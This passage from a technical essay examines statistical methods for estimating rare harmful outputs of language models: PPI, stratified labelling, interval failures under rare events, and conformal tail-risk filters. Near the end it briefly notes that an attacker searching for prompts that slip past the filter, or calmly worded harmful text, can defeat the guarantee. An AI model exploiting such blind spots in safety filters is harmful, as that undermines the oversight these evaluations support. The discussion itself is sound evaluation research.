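Basic PPI does a hundred times worse than ignoring the judge. The judge produces about a hundred false alarms for every harmful output, so its errors vary more than the harm does. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.009, but then it gains almost nothing from the judge. Stratified labelling does much better because the evaluator uses the judge to choose which outputs people read.

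Recent studies have mostly tested corrections based on human labels in settings where failures are common. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which the evaluator estimates from a small human-labelled set. The main illustration uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. If one output in 100,000 were harmful, 100 human-labelled outputs would almost certainly include no harmful ones, so the evaluator could not estimate the judge's detection rate.

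*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which introduces some bias but makes the estimate less noisy. It also divides the outputs into strata by the judge's confidence. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. But the strata are about equal in size, so even with ten of them, the highest-scoring 0.1% of outputs would make up only about 1% of their stratum.

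A weak judge can also lead to inaccurate estimates when failures are common. In the biology comparison where shared error rates ranked two models in the wrong order, Fiedler also tried PPI++ with separate labels for each model. This gave the right order but, with Mistral Large as judge, put the accuracy gap at 14.9 percentage points when the true gap was 4.8. The 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true value.

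### A test with rare events

Stratified labelling with 12,000 labels can also give false confidence. About 11,000 would go to unflagged outputs, of which one in a million is harmful, so there is a 99% chance that labellers would find no harm in them. The evaluator would then estimate the harm rate from the flagged outputs alone and calculate a standard error that is far too small. The formula is correct on average only because of the rare samples that do include a harmful unflagged output, which would raise the estimate enormously.

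*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) encountered this problem with real data. The paper compared methods for estimating how common something is when labels are expensive. One of its eight datasets had rare events, with 223 frauds among 142,404 card payments (about one in 640). Three of the methods used a fraud classifier to help choose which payments to label, and weighted the estimates to correct for that choice.

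With 3,560 labels, the 95% intervals from these three methods contained the true fraud rate in only 63% to 82% of 1,000 runs, compared with 92% for PPI and plain random sampling. The classifier had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the three methods seldom chose them. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that runs that included none of these frauds underestimated both the fraud rate and its uncertainty. They left the dataset out of their comparison of the methods' precision because narrow intervals aren't useful if they often miss the true rate.

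Fraud at one in 640 is still more than 150 times as common as harm at one in 100,000. Evaluators of rare harm should therefore distrust the usual intervals of plus or minus two standard errors and report a separate upper bound for the low-scoring outputs, even if that bound is very high.

### Conformal tail risk control

Human labels can also help to set a filter whose results meet a target, which avoids having to forecast how much harm an unfiltered model would do. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this for a tail average, such as the average human toxicity rating of the worst 10% of responses. The developer chooses a limit for this average, and the method finds the loosest filter that appears to respect it:

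1. Collect a sample of prompts, generate several responses to each, and have people rate them all.
2. For each possible cut-off on the classifier's score, keep only the responses that score below it, and record the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt.
3. Calculate the tail average of these worst ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cut-off for which the result, there and at every lower cut-off, stays within the limit.

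In use, the model generates responses until one scores below the cut-off. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the tail average of human ratings for the released responses will not exceed the limit. This guarantee requires no assumption about how well the classifier agrees with people, but a poor classifier needs a stricter cut-off, so the model has to generate more responses before one passes.

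Conformal methods usually require exchangeability, which means that the new cases could be swapped with the rated ones without changing the probabilities. The theorem here assumes something stronger, that all prompts are independent draws from one distribution. Chen, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if users start sending different prompts. An attacker who searches for prompts that get past the filter would cause such a change. The theorem for the main method proves the guarantee only in the limit of a large sample, although the paper's introduction describes it as valid for finite samples. Two variants of the method do have guarantees for finite samples, but they are more cautious and produce stricter filters.

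The experiment used 10,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and responses from Llama 2 7B. The researchers used Detoxify scores in place of human ratings. The classifiers they tested were three copies of Detoxify, each retrained on a deliberately biased selection of comments, and their rank correlations with the original ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. The method kept the tail average within its limit on the held-out test prompts, and the copies that agreed better with the original needed fewer attempts per released response.

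This result supports the mathematics but is little evidence about human judgment. The simulated rater always gives the same text the same score, while real annotators often disagree. The rater and the classifier also come from the same model, so they may miss the same harms. Both could give calmly worded poison instructions a low score, and the test would count that agreement as a success. Repeating the test with real people would be expensive because the researchers set the cut-off using 6,000 of the prompts with up to 32 responses each, so people would have to rate as many as 192,000 responses.

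The narrowest tail in the experiment was the worst 10% of prompts. If the filtered model gave a response with the maximum toxicity of 1 to one prompt in 100,000, the tail average would rise by at most 0.0001. The limits ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, so a model could stay within them and still produce 10,000 such responses per billion prompts.
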